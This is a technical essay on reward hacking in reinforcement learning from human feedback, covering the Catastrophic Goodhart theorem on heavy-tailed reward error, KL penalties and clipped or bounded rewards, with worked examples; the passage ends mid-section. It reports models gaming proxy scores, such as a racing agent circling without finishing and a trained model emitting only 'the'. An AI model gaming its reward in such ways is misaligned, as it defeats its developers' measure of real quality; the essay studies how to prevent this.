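# Bounded and transformed rewards as a defence against heavy-tailed reward error

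## Proxy rewards, heavy-tailed error and the KL penalty

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. A scoring procedure gives each of the model's outputs a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward is only a proxy for what the developers want, so a model can learn to score higher without becoming more useful. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. One remedy is to transform the reward so that no single output can earn an extreme score. Much of the case for doing so rests on a theorem about rare, very large errors in the reward, which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

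### Where the score comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. People look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A language model with one extra output layer then learns to give every response a number r, fitted so that

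P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result. The formula also puts no upper limit on r. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with a checker that marks each answer pass or fail.

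Whatever its origin, the score that training maximises is the proxy reward, U. The true value, V, is how good the output really is by the designers' standard. The error, X, is the difference between them, so that

U = V + X.

This holds by definition for any score. An output with a large positive X scores well above its true value, and an exploit is a kind of output that earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring. Kwa and colleagues cite an agent that learned to collect a high score in a racing video game without completing the course.

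### The KL penalty and the tilted policy

The usual safeguard is to keep the trained model close to the model it started from. A policy is a model seen as a probability distribution over outputs, and the base policy, π0, is the model before reward training. The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π0(y)), summed over all outputs y.

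If the base policy gives a particular output one time in a thousand, a policy that always gives that output has a KL divergence of ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats from the base policy. Training with a KL penalty maximises the average of U minus β times the KL divergence. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so optimisation is stronger.

The problem has an exact solution. With Z standing for the average of exp(U/β) under the base policy, let

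π*(y) = π0(y) exp(U(y)/β) / Z.

Lambert shows that the training objective equals a constant, β ln Z, minus β times the divergence of π from π*. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* maximises the objective. It is called the tilted policy because it shifts the base probabilities towards high scores. If one output scores 2 points more than another, tilting multiplies the odds in its favour by e² ≈ 7.4 at β = 1 and by e⁴ ≈ 55 at β = 0.5.

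The KL penalty relies on the hope that the reward model is accurate on outputs like those it learned from, so that a policy that stays close to them will meet few bad errors. In support of this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton, whose experiments Kwa and colleagues build on, found that true quality starts to fall once the KL divergence grows too large. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive a matching result, that the gap between training on an error-free reward and training on a proxy grows with the size of the error and with 1/β. These results suggest choosing a large enough β, but whether any β is large enough depends on the tails of the reward error.

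### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability P(U > t) for large t. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(st) × P(U > t) goes to infinity as t grows, for every s > 0. It is light-tailed if the probability falls at least exponentially fast.

The Pareto distribution with P(U > t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1 is heavy-tailed, since e^(st)/t² grows without limit for any positive s. The normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, is light-tailed, because its tail shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2). At t = 10 the Pareto tail still holds one outcome in a hundred. A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws. Every bounded quantity is light-tailed, since beyond the bound the probability is zero. (Usage varies: *Best-of-Tails* (2026) applies "heavy tail" to bounded rewards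 when many outputs lie close to the maximum, which is a different property.)

### How a heavy tail defeats the penalty

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution with an average above M and a KL divergence from the original of less than ε nats.

Suppose the base policy's proxy reward follows a Pareto distribution with P(U > t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1, which gives an average of 2. One in 100 million outputs scores above 10,000, and those outputs average 20,000. A policy that produces such outputs with probability 0.001, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises the average reward by about 0.001 × 20,000 = 20. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 × ln 0.999, which is 0.0115 − 0.0010, or about 0.01 nats. With a higher threshold and a suitably lower probability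 of exceeding it, the reward increase can be larger and the KL divergence smaller.

| Scores above | Base probability | New probability | Rise in average U | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | 20 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.0017 |
| 100,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00001 | 2,000 | 0.00024 |

A sample of a thousand outputs from the policy in the bottom row has about a 1% chance of including any of the extreme ones. With a normally distributed reward, a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats can raise the average by at most 0.145 standard deviations, and a rise of 20 standard deviations requires 200 nats.

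The proof uses the fact that raising the probability of scores above t to c/t is enough to raise the average score by about c. The resulting KL divergence is roughly c/t times log(1/p), where p is the original probability of those scores. If the tail were exponential, with p = e^(−a·t), log(1/p) would be a·t and the KL divergence would be roughly c·a, however large t became. If the tail is heavier than every exponential, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

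Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, which build a text token by token and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text. Under those conditions a policy can rescale the probability of each output by a factor that depends only on its score, so the same argument applies. They assume nothing about how error and true value are related. In this situation the tilted policy does not exist, because Z is infinite at every β, and the training objective has no maximum.

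A companion theorem covers the true value, V. If V is light-tailed under the base policy, a small KL divergence can change its average only a little, and the change vanishes as the divergence does. So when the error makes the proxy reward U heavy-tailed while V stays light-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their true value ends up no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. In the discussion under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the online essay from which the paper grew, one reader objected that ending up where one started is not very bad. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses one skill entirely while learning another, and that a model no better aligned than its base model is a bad outcome for its developer.

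The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence will both grow during training, which would allow the true value V to rise. They are more pessimistic about setups that hold the divergence at a fixed target, where they expect, without proof, that V stays near the base level.

They also produced the pattern deliberately by training Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They treated a reward model's score as the true value and added a heavy-tailed error based on the number of times "the" appeared. The penalty adjusted automatically to keep the divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" a little too often. Later it wrote almost nothing but "the", and the proxy reward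 passed a billion. Because the error was artificial, the run shows that the mechanism can operate in real training, but not how often it does.

### When the error is light-tailed

The contrasting theorem assumes that V and X are light-tailed and independent of each other, that V has no upper limit, and that U has a continuous distribution. Under these conditions, the true value of the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero, so harder optimisation always helps. This happens because the tilted policy's factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), and under independence the error's factor doesn't affect V, which rises as if training had rewarded it directly. If V and X are normal with standard deviations 2 and 1, tilting raises the average of V by 4/β and that of X by 1/β.

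Kwa and colleagues find the same divide when optimisation means selection instead of a KL penalty. They keep only the outputs with U above a threshold t, and let t rise. Selection fails if, in addition to independence, the error X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed, and the tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. The average V of the selected outputs then falls back to its average over all outputs, because an output that clears a very high threshold almost always does so through one huge error, which carries no information about V. If instead reaching each further unit of X becomes arbitrarily less likely as X grows, as with a normal distribution, the average V of the selected outputs goes to infinity. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that fewer than 1% of normal outcomes at least 4 standard deviations above the mean reach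 5, so a high total is most likely to come from a moderate amount of both error and value.

Kwa and colleagues found results consistent with this when they simulated best-of-n selection, with n up to 65,536. This method draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With normal error, the true value of the selected output kept rising as n grew. In five of six combinations with lognormal or Student-t error, both heavy-tailed, it rose and then began to decline at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000. With Lévy error, which has a still heavier tail, the true value never rose clearly above zero.

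The reassuring result for light-tailed error assumes that the error is independent of V, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. They give a counterexample in which V is normal with standard deviation 1. The error averages zero at every V, but its standard deviation is 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. Almost all very high scores then come from outputs with mediocre V, so the average V of the selected outputs tends to zero, although every error is light-tailed. A critic in the discussion of the essay made the same point less formally, arguing that a sufficiently clever manipulative argument breaks the ordinary link between a judge's opinion and the truth, and that independent random noise is a poor model of this. Kwa and colleagues also favour dependence as the explanation for why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw overoptimisation even though reward models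 look light-tailed.

### Are real rewards heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models. They also scored 16,000 responses from a chat model with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The score distributions were consistent with light tails, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for adversarial inputs to Starling but found none worth exploiting, since using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points.

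Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but show that this is easily changed. They raised a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign so that the order of the scores didn't change, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result with a KL penalty. Quality, as judged by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward kept climbing. Part of the effect may be due to magnitude alone, since β stayed at 1 while the largest scores grew enormously. Replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability more heavily, largely prevented the collapse. They also trained a policy to attack a reward model with token sequences that can decode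 to nonsense, and under the KL penalty a thick upper tail appeared even though the scores had not been transformed. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed on the outputs developers sample and still give extreme scores to the outputs that optimisation finds.

Strictly speaking, none of these rewards is heavy-tailed, because a model with a finite context window has finitely many outputs, and any score on a finite set has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. In the Pareto example, a maximum score of a billion would stop the average from rising forever but would barely change the rows of the table. A bound protects against heavy-tailed error only if it is low enough to matter at the chosen β.

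### Four changes of scale

Kwa and colleagues name a light-tailed or bounded reward as the remedy, although they warn that a bound could make a stock-trading agent indifferent to huge gains and losses. The bound must apply to each output's score. If training instead maximises a bounded function of the average reward, minus the KL penalty, a few extreme outputs from a heavy-tailed reward can still push that function close to its cap with very little divergence. Training can then improve the objective only by reducing the divergence, which returns true value to the base level.

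Developers can bound or compress individual scores in four main ways. All four are monotone, meaning they never reverse the order of two scores, at least among outputs scored together. The sigmoid and the logarithm are also strict, meaning they create no ties, while clipping ties every score beyond the limit c. A rank depends on the other outputs in the group, so the same output can earn a different reward in a different group. The last column shows the results for scores of 0, 2 and 100, with c = 5 for clipping and the three scores ranked as one group.

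| Change of scale | New reward | Range | 0, 2 and 100 become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | max(−c, min(U, c)) | −c to c | 0, 2, 5 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−U)) | 0 to 1 | 0.50, 0.88, 1.00 |
| Logarithm | ln(1 + U) if U ≥ 0; −ln(1 − U) if U < 0 | unbounded | 0, 1.10, 4.62 |
| Rank among n outputs | (number of outputs with a lower score)/(n − 1) | 0 to 1 | 0, 0.50, 1.00 |

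## What a bounded reward guarantees

Clipping, the sigmoid and ranking all confine every score to an interval. If R is the width of that interval, clipping to between −c and c gives R = 2c, and the sigmoid gives R = 1. Whatever the errors look like, R alone limits how far training can raise the average reward and how much more likely it can make any single output. The signed logarithm is unbounded, so these guarantees don't cover it.

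### A ceiling on the average reward

The objective of training with a KL penalty can never exceed β ln Z, where Z is again the average of exp(U/β) under the base policy. So for every policy π and every β,

average of U under π ≤ β ln Z + β·KL.

With a heavy-tailed reward Z is infinite and the inequality rules nothing out. With a reward of range R, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability theory, gives

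β ln Z ≤ average of U under π0 + R²/(8β).

The lemma relies on the fact that a quantity confined to an interval of width R has a variance of at most R²/4, which it reaches when half the probability is at each end. The slope of ln Z with respect to 1/β is the average reward under the tilted policy, and the slope of that average is the reward's variance under the same policy. Integrating the R²/4 bound twice from 1/β = 0 gives the lemma's R²/8.

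Putting the two inequalities together, the rise in the average reward is at most β·KL + R²/(8β). This is true for every β, including values nobody used in training, so we can pick the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is β = R/√(8·KL), and the result is

rise in the average of U ≤ R·√(KL/2).

*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) lists the formula as a lemma. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives it from Pinsker's inequality, which uses the KL divergence between two distributions to bound the difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. Mroueh considers bounded rewards unrealistic for reward models and extends the result to sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails fall at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. The ceiling is then σ√(2·KL), where σ acts like a standard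 deviation. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) uses the same version. A reward with range R therefore behaves, at worst, like a normal reward with standard deviation R/2. Mroueh also points out that no training algorithm can exceed the ceiling, because it depends only on the base policy's rewards and the KL divergence.

How close training can get to this ceiling depends on the base policy. If a checker gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the base policy passes half the time, a divergence of 0.02 nats is enough to raise the pass rate to about 60%, almost exactly the 10-point rise the formula allows. If the base policy passes only 1% of the time, the same divergence can raise the pass rate to at most about 3.6%, far less than the formula allows. Above 2 nats the formula allows a rise of more than R, which is impossible, so it is informative only for smaller divergences.

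### A cap on each output's probability

The tilted policy gives output y the probability π0(y) exp(U(y)/β)/Z. Z is an average of exp(U/β), so it can't be smaller than exp(U_min/β), where U_min is the lowest possible score. It follows that

π*(y)/π0(y) ≤ exp((U(y) − U_min)/β) ≤ exp(R/β).

No output becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was. Nor does any group of outputs, so if the base policy produces some kind of harm once in a million outputs, the tilted policy produces it at most exp(R/β) times in a million. (Quantilizers, which draw at random from the best-scoring fraction of the base policy's outputs, rely on a cap of the same kind.)

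The cap depends only on the ratio R/β. Multiplying every reward and β by ten leaves the tilted policy unchanged, so the reward range alone doesn't determine the cap.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use the same cap for a different purpose. They measure how hard it is for training to discover good outputs by the largest ratio of optimal to base probability, which is roughly the number of base outputs one must draw to find a high reward. Since that ratio is at most exp(R/β), a low R/β keeps the search short, but only because the optimal policy cannot make much rarer outputs likely. The cap limits a correct proof that the base policy finds once in a million attempts as much as it limits an equally rare exploit.

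The cap is relative to the reference policy in the KL penalty, which need not be the original model. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026), which assumes a bounded reward such as a verifier's score, measures the divergence from whichever recent copy of the model generated the training data. This suits training systems that run many copies of a model in parallel, but the reference changes during training. If k successive rounds each reach their optimum for whole responses, the cap relative to the original model is exp(kR/β), the same as for one round with β divided by k.

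The other condition is that the environment responds deterministically to the model's actions. Plain text generation meets this condition, but an agent using a website or tool with unpredictable responses does not. In a deterministic setting, R/β limits the combined growth factor over all steps, but with random responses the combined factor can exceed that limit. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) proves a weaker guarantee. If the optimal policy gives an event probability p, the base policy must have given it a probability of at least a constant times a power of p, where the exponent grows with R/β. If the exponent were 2 and the constant 1, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy could have a one-in-a-thousand chance under the optimal policy.

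### How large a bound is too large

The Pareto example shows why the size of the bound matters. With the raw reward, raising the probability of scores above 10,000 to 0.001 increased the average reward by about 20, with a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats. Clipping at 10 reduces each of those scores to 10, while the base average falls only from 2 to 1.9. The same shift then adds only 0.001 × 8.1 = 0.0081 to the average. At β = 1 this is less than the penalty of 0.0105, so the shift lowers the training objective. Clipping at 10,000 instead leaves a gain of about 10 for the same penalty.

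The ceiling formula leads to the same conclusion. At 0.0105 nats, the rise under any policy is at most 0.65 with the clip at 10 and at most 725 with the clip at 10,000. Both rewards are bounded and therefore light-tailed, but only the lower clip gives useful protection.

A low bound can also fail if optimisation is strong enough. Suppose R = 1, an exploit with a base probability of one in a million scores 1, and everything else scores 0. The exploit's share of the tilted policy's outputs is then as follows.

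| β | Growth cap, exp(1/β) | Exploit's share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.08 | 268,000 | 21% |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 62% |
| 0.06 | 17 million | 95% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the exploit from a small share of the model's outputs to nearly all of them. Its share reaches one half at β = R/ln(1/p), where p is the exploit's probability under the base policy. Here that is 1/13.8, or about 0.072. Because p enters through a logarithm, making the exploit a thousand times rarer lowers this value only to 0.048. The table describes the worst case, in which nothing else earns the top score. If a tenth of the base policy's outputs also scored 1, the exploit's share would stay below one in 100,000 at every β.

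### The three-output example

A small example lets us compare transforms by hand. The base policy produces three kinds of outputs. Ordinary outputs make up 90% and have U = 0 and V = 0. Good ones make up 9.9% and have U = 2 and V = 2. Exploits make up 0.1% and have U = 100 and V = 0. The average true value under the base policy is 0.198.

With the raw rewards and β = 1, tilting gives the ordinary outputs a weight of 0.9, the good ones 0.099 × e² ≈ 0.73, and the exploits 0.001 × e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴⁰. The tilted policy therefore produces almost nothing but exploits, and its average true value falls to nearly zero, lower than before tilting.

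Raising β doesn't fix the raw reward. The share of good outputs peaks at 10.3%, at β ≈ 34, up from 9.9% before training. At that β, the good outputs' 2-point advantage has little effect, and at a smaller β the exploits' 100 points start to displace the good outputs. With a bounded reward, if R/β is at most 4.6, the growth cap keeps exploits below 10% of outputs no matter how high they scored originally. At β = 1, a range of 4.6 still leaves room for the whole 2-point gap between ordinary and good outputs.

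The failure comes from large scores and exponential tilting together, so changing the method of optimisation also helps. Best-of-n selection draws n outputs and keeps one, so it can't make any output more than n times as likely. With n = 16 and the raw rewards, the selected output is good 80% of the time and an exploit 1.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues show theoretically that best-of-n avoids the severe failure that a KL penalty permits when reward tails are heavy but still fall faster than a power law. They also derive the optimal policy when Rényi divergence replaces KL. With the order-2 version of that divergence, an output's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and outputs below the threshold get zero probability. With the threshold at 0, the example's policy still produces 34% worthless exploits, but the other 66% of its outputs are good, which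 is far better than any β achieves with the KL penalty.

### Squashing each reward or squashing the average

Both guarantees fail if training squashes the average reward instead of each score, for example by maximising

σ(average of U) − β·KL.

Kwa and colleagues show that optimising a heavy-tailed reward under a KL penalty returns true value to roughly the base level. In the Pareto example, a KL divergence of 0.00024 nats is already enough to make the sigmoid of the reward practically 1. The objective can't exceed 1 − β·KL, so any policy that scores within 0.001 of the maximum of 1 must have a KL divergence below 0.001/β.

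The same calculus applies to rewards that aren't heavy-tailed. A small change in the policy changes σ(average of U) by the slope of σ at the current average times the change in the average. The slope is the same for all outputs, so it only rescales the reward, and the best policy is an ordinary tilted policy on the raw reward with β divided by that slope. In the three-output example, an exploit still gets fifty times the reward of a good output. The optimum at β = 1 has 10.2% good outputs and 3.1% exploits. No other β can raise good outputs above the 10.3% maximum under raw rewards, since every solution is one of the same tilted policies. Applying the sigmoid to each score instead reduces the exploits' lead over good outputs from 98 points to 0.12.

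In a toy model by Kwa and colleagues, an AI can adjust the quality of its normal responses, how often it produces exploits, and how severe they are, meaning how large the error is. If its KL divergence from the base policy is fixed, it gains most by making exploits more severe and letting the quality of its normal responses fall. When each score is bounded, an exploit that already earns the maximum can't earn more by becoming more severe. Exploits can then raise the average score only by becoming more frequent, which increases the KL divergence.

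### Why true value need not rise

The theorem on light-tailed error doesn't show that bounding the reward makes harder optimisation beneficial. A bounded reward is light-tailed, but the theorem also assumes an unbounded V and an independent error, and a bounded transform destroys the independence.

For example, let V and X be independent and normal, with standard deviations 2 and 1, and clip U at 5. Before clipping, an output with V = 8 is as likely to score too high as too low. After clipping, its score is at most 5, so its error is −3 or lower. The error now depends on V, and the best outputs have the most negative errors. The theorem's conclusion also fails. With the raw reward, the average true value would grow without limit as β shrinks. With the clipped reward, the policy instead approaches the base policy restricted to outputs with U of at least 5, whose average V is about 4.6. Clipping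 therefore lowers the true value that strong optimisation can reach, and in this benign case there was no failure for it to prevent.

More generally, when the error X depends on the true value V, its contribution to the tilt no longer cancels out. Each true value v gains or loses probability through an extra factor, the average of exp(X/β) among outputs with V = v. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives a factor of this kind for a reward that mixes true quality with a spurious component. It also gives a two-point example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive before training.

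The same thing can happen when all scores are between 0 and 1. Suppose 60% of the base policy's outputs are mediocre (U = V = 0.2), 30% are good (U = V = 0.8), and 10% are confident nonsense (U = 1, V = 0). The correlation between U and V under the base policy is 0.53, so a developer checking a sample would conclude that the scorer works fairly well.

| β | Average U | Average V | Share of confident nonsense |
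|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.46 | 0.36 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 71% |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 95% |

True value rises and then collapses while the proxy reward keeps increasing. This is the pattern of overoptimisation, and it needs no heavy tail.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence between V and X directly, with selection of outputs above a rising threshold t as their model of optimisation. When V and X are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average V of the selected outputs grows like

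t × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They present this as good news, since true value goes to infinity whatever the covariance. But that result depends on their assumption that V varies more than the error. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so true value falls steadily as the threshold rises, even though everything in the example is light-tailed.

In their other case, a lighter error tail makes the result worse, because the largest errors tend to come with the smallest V. V follows an exponential distribution and the error X follows a Pareto distribution. As the threshold t rises, the average V of the selected outputs falls towards zero, the minimum of V, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. It shrinks like 1/t² when P(X > t) is proportional to 1/t², and like 1/t⁴ when P(X > t) is proportional to 1/t⁴.

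The ceiling on average reward does not guarantee that true value rises. True value V equals the proxy reward U minus the error X, so its average rises by the gain in U minus the gain in X. If U and V both lie between 0 and 1, X lies between −1 and 1 and has a range of 2, so the ceiling lets it gain as much as 2√(KL/2), while U can gain at most √(KL/2). The resulting floor on the gain in V is below zero at every level of optimisation. Mroueh's results on true value are also upper limits, and they are lower when the proxy overestimates more as the policy moves away from the base.

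The bound limits how fast true value can decline as β decreases. For a reward of range R, the argument behind Hoeffding's lemma also shows that the tilted policy's KL divergence is at most R²/(8β²). The ceiling formula applies to any bounded quantity, in either direction, so the average of V can't move by more than the range of V times R/(4β). With R = 1 and β = 1, true value on a scale from 0 to 1 can fall by at most 0.25. At β = 0.25 the limit reaches 1, the whole scale, so it rules out no decline at that β or below.

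## Clipping at a fixed value

Hard clipping is the simplest way to bound a reward. It leaves scores between −c and c unchanged and moves all others to the nearer limit. With a limit of 10, the difference in reward between scores of 1 and 2 is the same as before, but scores of 10 and 100 now give the same reward.

### Where the best limit lies

In the three-output example, ordinary outputs score 0, good outputs score 2 and exploits score 100, but only good outputs have any true value. The table shows what the tilted policy produces under different clipping limits. The base policy's average true value is 0.198.

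| Limit | Good outputs, β = 1 | Exploits, β = 1 | Average V, β = 1 | Average V, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0% | 0.2% | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 44.6% | 0.5% | 0.89 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 41.1% | 8.3% | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 3.1% | 93.1% | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Raising the limit from 1 to 2 widens the gap in reward between good outputs and ordinary ones. Exploits gain just as much, but they start out so rare that this hardly matters. Above 2, good outputs already receive their full score, so only exploits gain. Setting the limit at 5 is a small mistake at β = 1 but a serious one at β = 0.5, where exploits make up 78% of outputs.

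The same reasoning gives a rule for any reward. Raising the limit from c to c + δ, for a small δ, multiplies the weight of every output that scores above c by exp(δ/β) and leaves the other weights alone. Average true value therefore rises if the outputs above c are better, on average, than the policy's outputs as a whole, and it falls if they are worse. Tilting doesn't change the proportions among the outputs above c, since they all have the same clipped score. Their average true value is thus the same as under the base policy. It pays to keep raising the limit as long as

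average of V among base outputs with U > c is greater than average of V under the tilted policy.

In the example, the left side is 1.98 for any limit below 2 and zero for any limit from 2 up to 100, so the best limit is 2. The proxy can be badly wrong about individual outputs below that point, as long as selecting for a high score still yields better outputs than the policy already produces.

### Why developers rarely know the best limit

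A reward model's scores have no natural zero point, so the effect of a fixed limit depends on an arbitrary offset. Adding 3 to every score leaves the unclipped tilted policy unchanged but changes the effect of a clip. In the example at β = 1, a limit of 5 gives an average true value of 0.82. The same limit gives 0.89 if we first add 3 to every score, and 0.32 if we first subtract 3. If a reward model's scores run higher on some prompts than on others, a single fixed limit falls at a different point relative to the typical scores on each prompt.

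Even with a settled zero point, applying the rule requires knowing the true value of high-scoring outputs, and the outputs that matter may be too rare to appear in a sample. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a language model that acts as a judge. In its simplified case, the judge scores a good output correctly but overrates K different bad ones, which together make up a fraction ε of the base policy's outputs. The judge's average squared error on base-policy samples is proportional to ε, so the judge looks accurate if the bad outputs are rare. Experts then label some outputs, and the developers correct the judge on those outputs only.

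With K = 100 and ε = 0.001, Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem implies that even with 71,000 labels on base-policy samples, a strongly optimised model would, with 95% probability, produce bad outputs at least 11% of the time. About 1,500 labels are enough if they cover what the paper calls the envelope, a distribution that favours any output that training on some nearby reward would make likely. Their method corrects the judge instead of clipping its scores, but a developer looking for the point where the scores stop being informative would face the same shortage of labels.

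Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, find the reward between 0 and a cap B whose tilted policy serves the user best. It gives B to every response whose value to the user exceeds a threshold and 0 to the rest. The threshold equals the average value that the resulting policy delivers, which is the same balance as in the clipping rule. It differs from prompt to prompt, and they estimate it by sampling responses from the base policy.

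Wang and colleagues' motivating example shows why rewards that match the user's values may not be the best ones for training. A base policy gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%, and the user values these answers at 1 and 2. Training on those values at β = 1 raises the neutral answer only to 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. The cap B limits how far the developer can exaggerate the difference, because it keeps the KL divergence from the base policy within a constant multiple of B/β. They add that a cap alone isn't enough, since the rewards below it also need the right shape.

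The theorem assumes that the developer knows the user's true values, and the result can be poor if the developer uses a flawed proxy instead. If we apply it to the proxy reward in the three-output example, with B = 5 and β = 1, the threshold is about 13. Only the exploits score above that, so only they receive the reward. The policy's average true value is then 0.17, lower than before training and far below the 0.82 from a plain clip at 5. With B = 2, the threshold is 1.3 and the policy is the same as under a clip at 2.

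### Clipped scores in Atari games

Research on agents that learn to play Atari video games conventionally uses the change in the game's score, clipped to between −1 and 1, as the reward. Kwa and colleagues, citing a 2018 paper by Machado and colleagues on how to evaluate such agents, give this as an example of a setting where changing the scale can be harmless because the raw reward isn't quite what the designers want anyway.

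However, the convention changes what the agent learns to pursue. If a game awards whole points, every gain counts as 1 and every loss as −1, whatever their size. An agent trained on clipped rewards would rather hit five targets worth 10 points each than four worth 1,000 each, although it would score 50 points instead of 4,000. For a designer who cares about the game score, clipping has introduced an error into the reward.

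This kind of clip also limits the reward at each step, not the total over the game. Over T steps an agent can collect anything from −T to T, so the range R in the earlier guarantees is 2T. With a thousand steps and β = 1, the cap on how much more likely any outcome can become is exp(2,000), which is too large to be a meaningful restriction. The clip does not reduce the reward from an exploit that repeatedly earns one point at a time. The same problem arises for a language-model agent that receives a reward after every action, so its developers have to bound the total reward to get useful guarantees.

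### When the true value has extreme values

The main objection to clipping is that extreme outcomes are real in some tasks. Kwa and colleagues warn about a stock-trading agent, whose natural reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so in their view clipping the reward could itself cause misspecification.

The following table compares three strategies. The clip applies to the result of each trade, since that is what a developer can observe.

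| Strategy | True average | Average, clipped to ±5 | Average, clipped at +5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 1 (99%) or loses 200 (1%) | −1.01 | 0.94 | −1.01 |
| Loses 1 (90%) or gains 50 (10%) | 4.10 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Doesn't trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clipping in both directions makes the ruinous strategy look best and the profitable one look worst. This is possible because clipping can reverse the order of two average scores, even though it never reverses the order of two individual scores. The reversal can't happen when a given output always receives the same score, as with a reward model that scores a finished text. It becomes a risk when an agent can take the same action and have it turn out well or badly.

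The last column suggests clipping only the top as a partial remedy. Exploits are overestimates, so an upper limit is enough to restrain them. Half of the base policy's outputs score at least the median score m, so Z is at least ½·exp(m/β). No output can then become more than 2·exp((c − m)/β) times as likely as it was, however low the worst scores are. With only an upper limit, the trading agent learns to avoid ruin but still passes up the profitable strategy, because a limit of 5 gives a gain of 50 the same reward as a gain of 5.

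The objection applies when the reward measures profit correctly, because outputs with higher scores are then always better and raising the limit always helps. The case for a limit depends on the proxy becoming less trustworthy as scores rise.

Outside finance, the objection matters most where a few extreme outcomes account for much of the value and the raw reward measures them correctly. It doesn't apply to a pass-or-fail mathematics checker, which gives every correct answer the same reward. It is more plausible for research, where one discovery may be worth more than thousands of routine results, but a reward model that gives a research proposal an enormous score has probably made a mistake, so a clip would remove mostly error. The objection applies better to large harms. An agent that deletes a company's records has done far more damage than one that formats a report badly, and the deletion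 may be easy to verify. A lower limit would punish both equally, which is a reason not to set one when penalties are reliable.

### Users who disagree

Human preferences raise a similar problem even when nobody's preferences are extreme. A choice between two responses shows which one a person prefers but gives little information about how strongly. If users disagree, a method that learns only from choices may neglect something a few people want very much.

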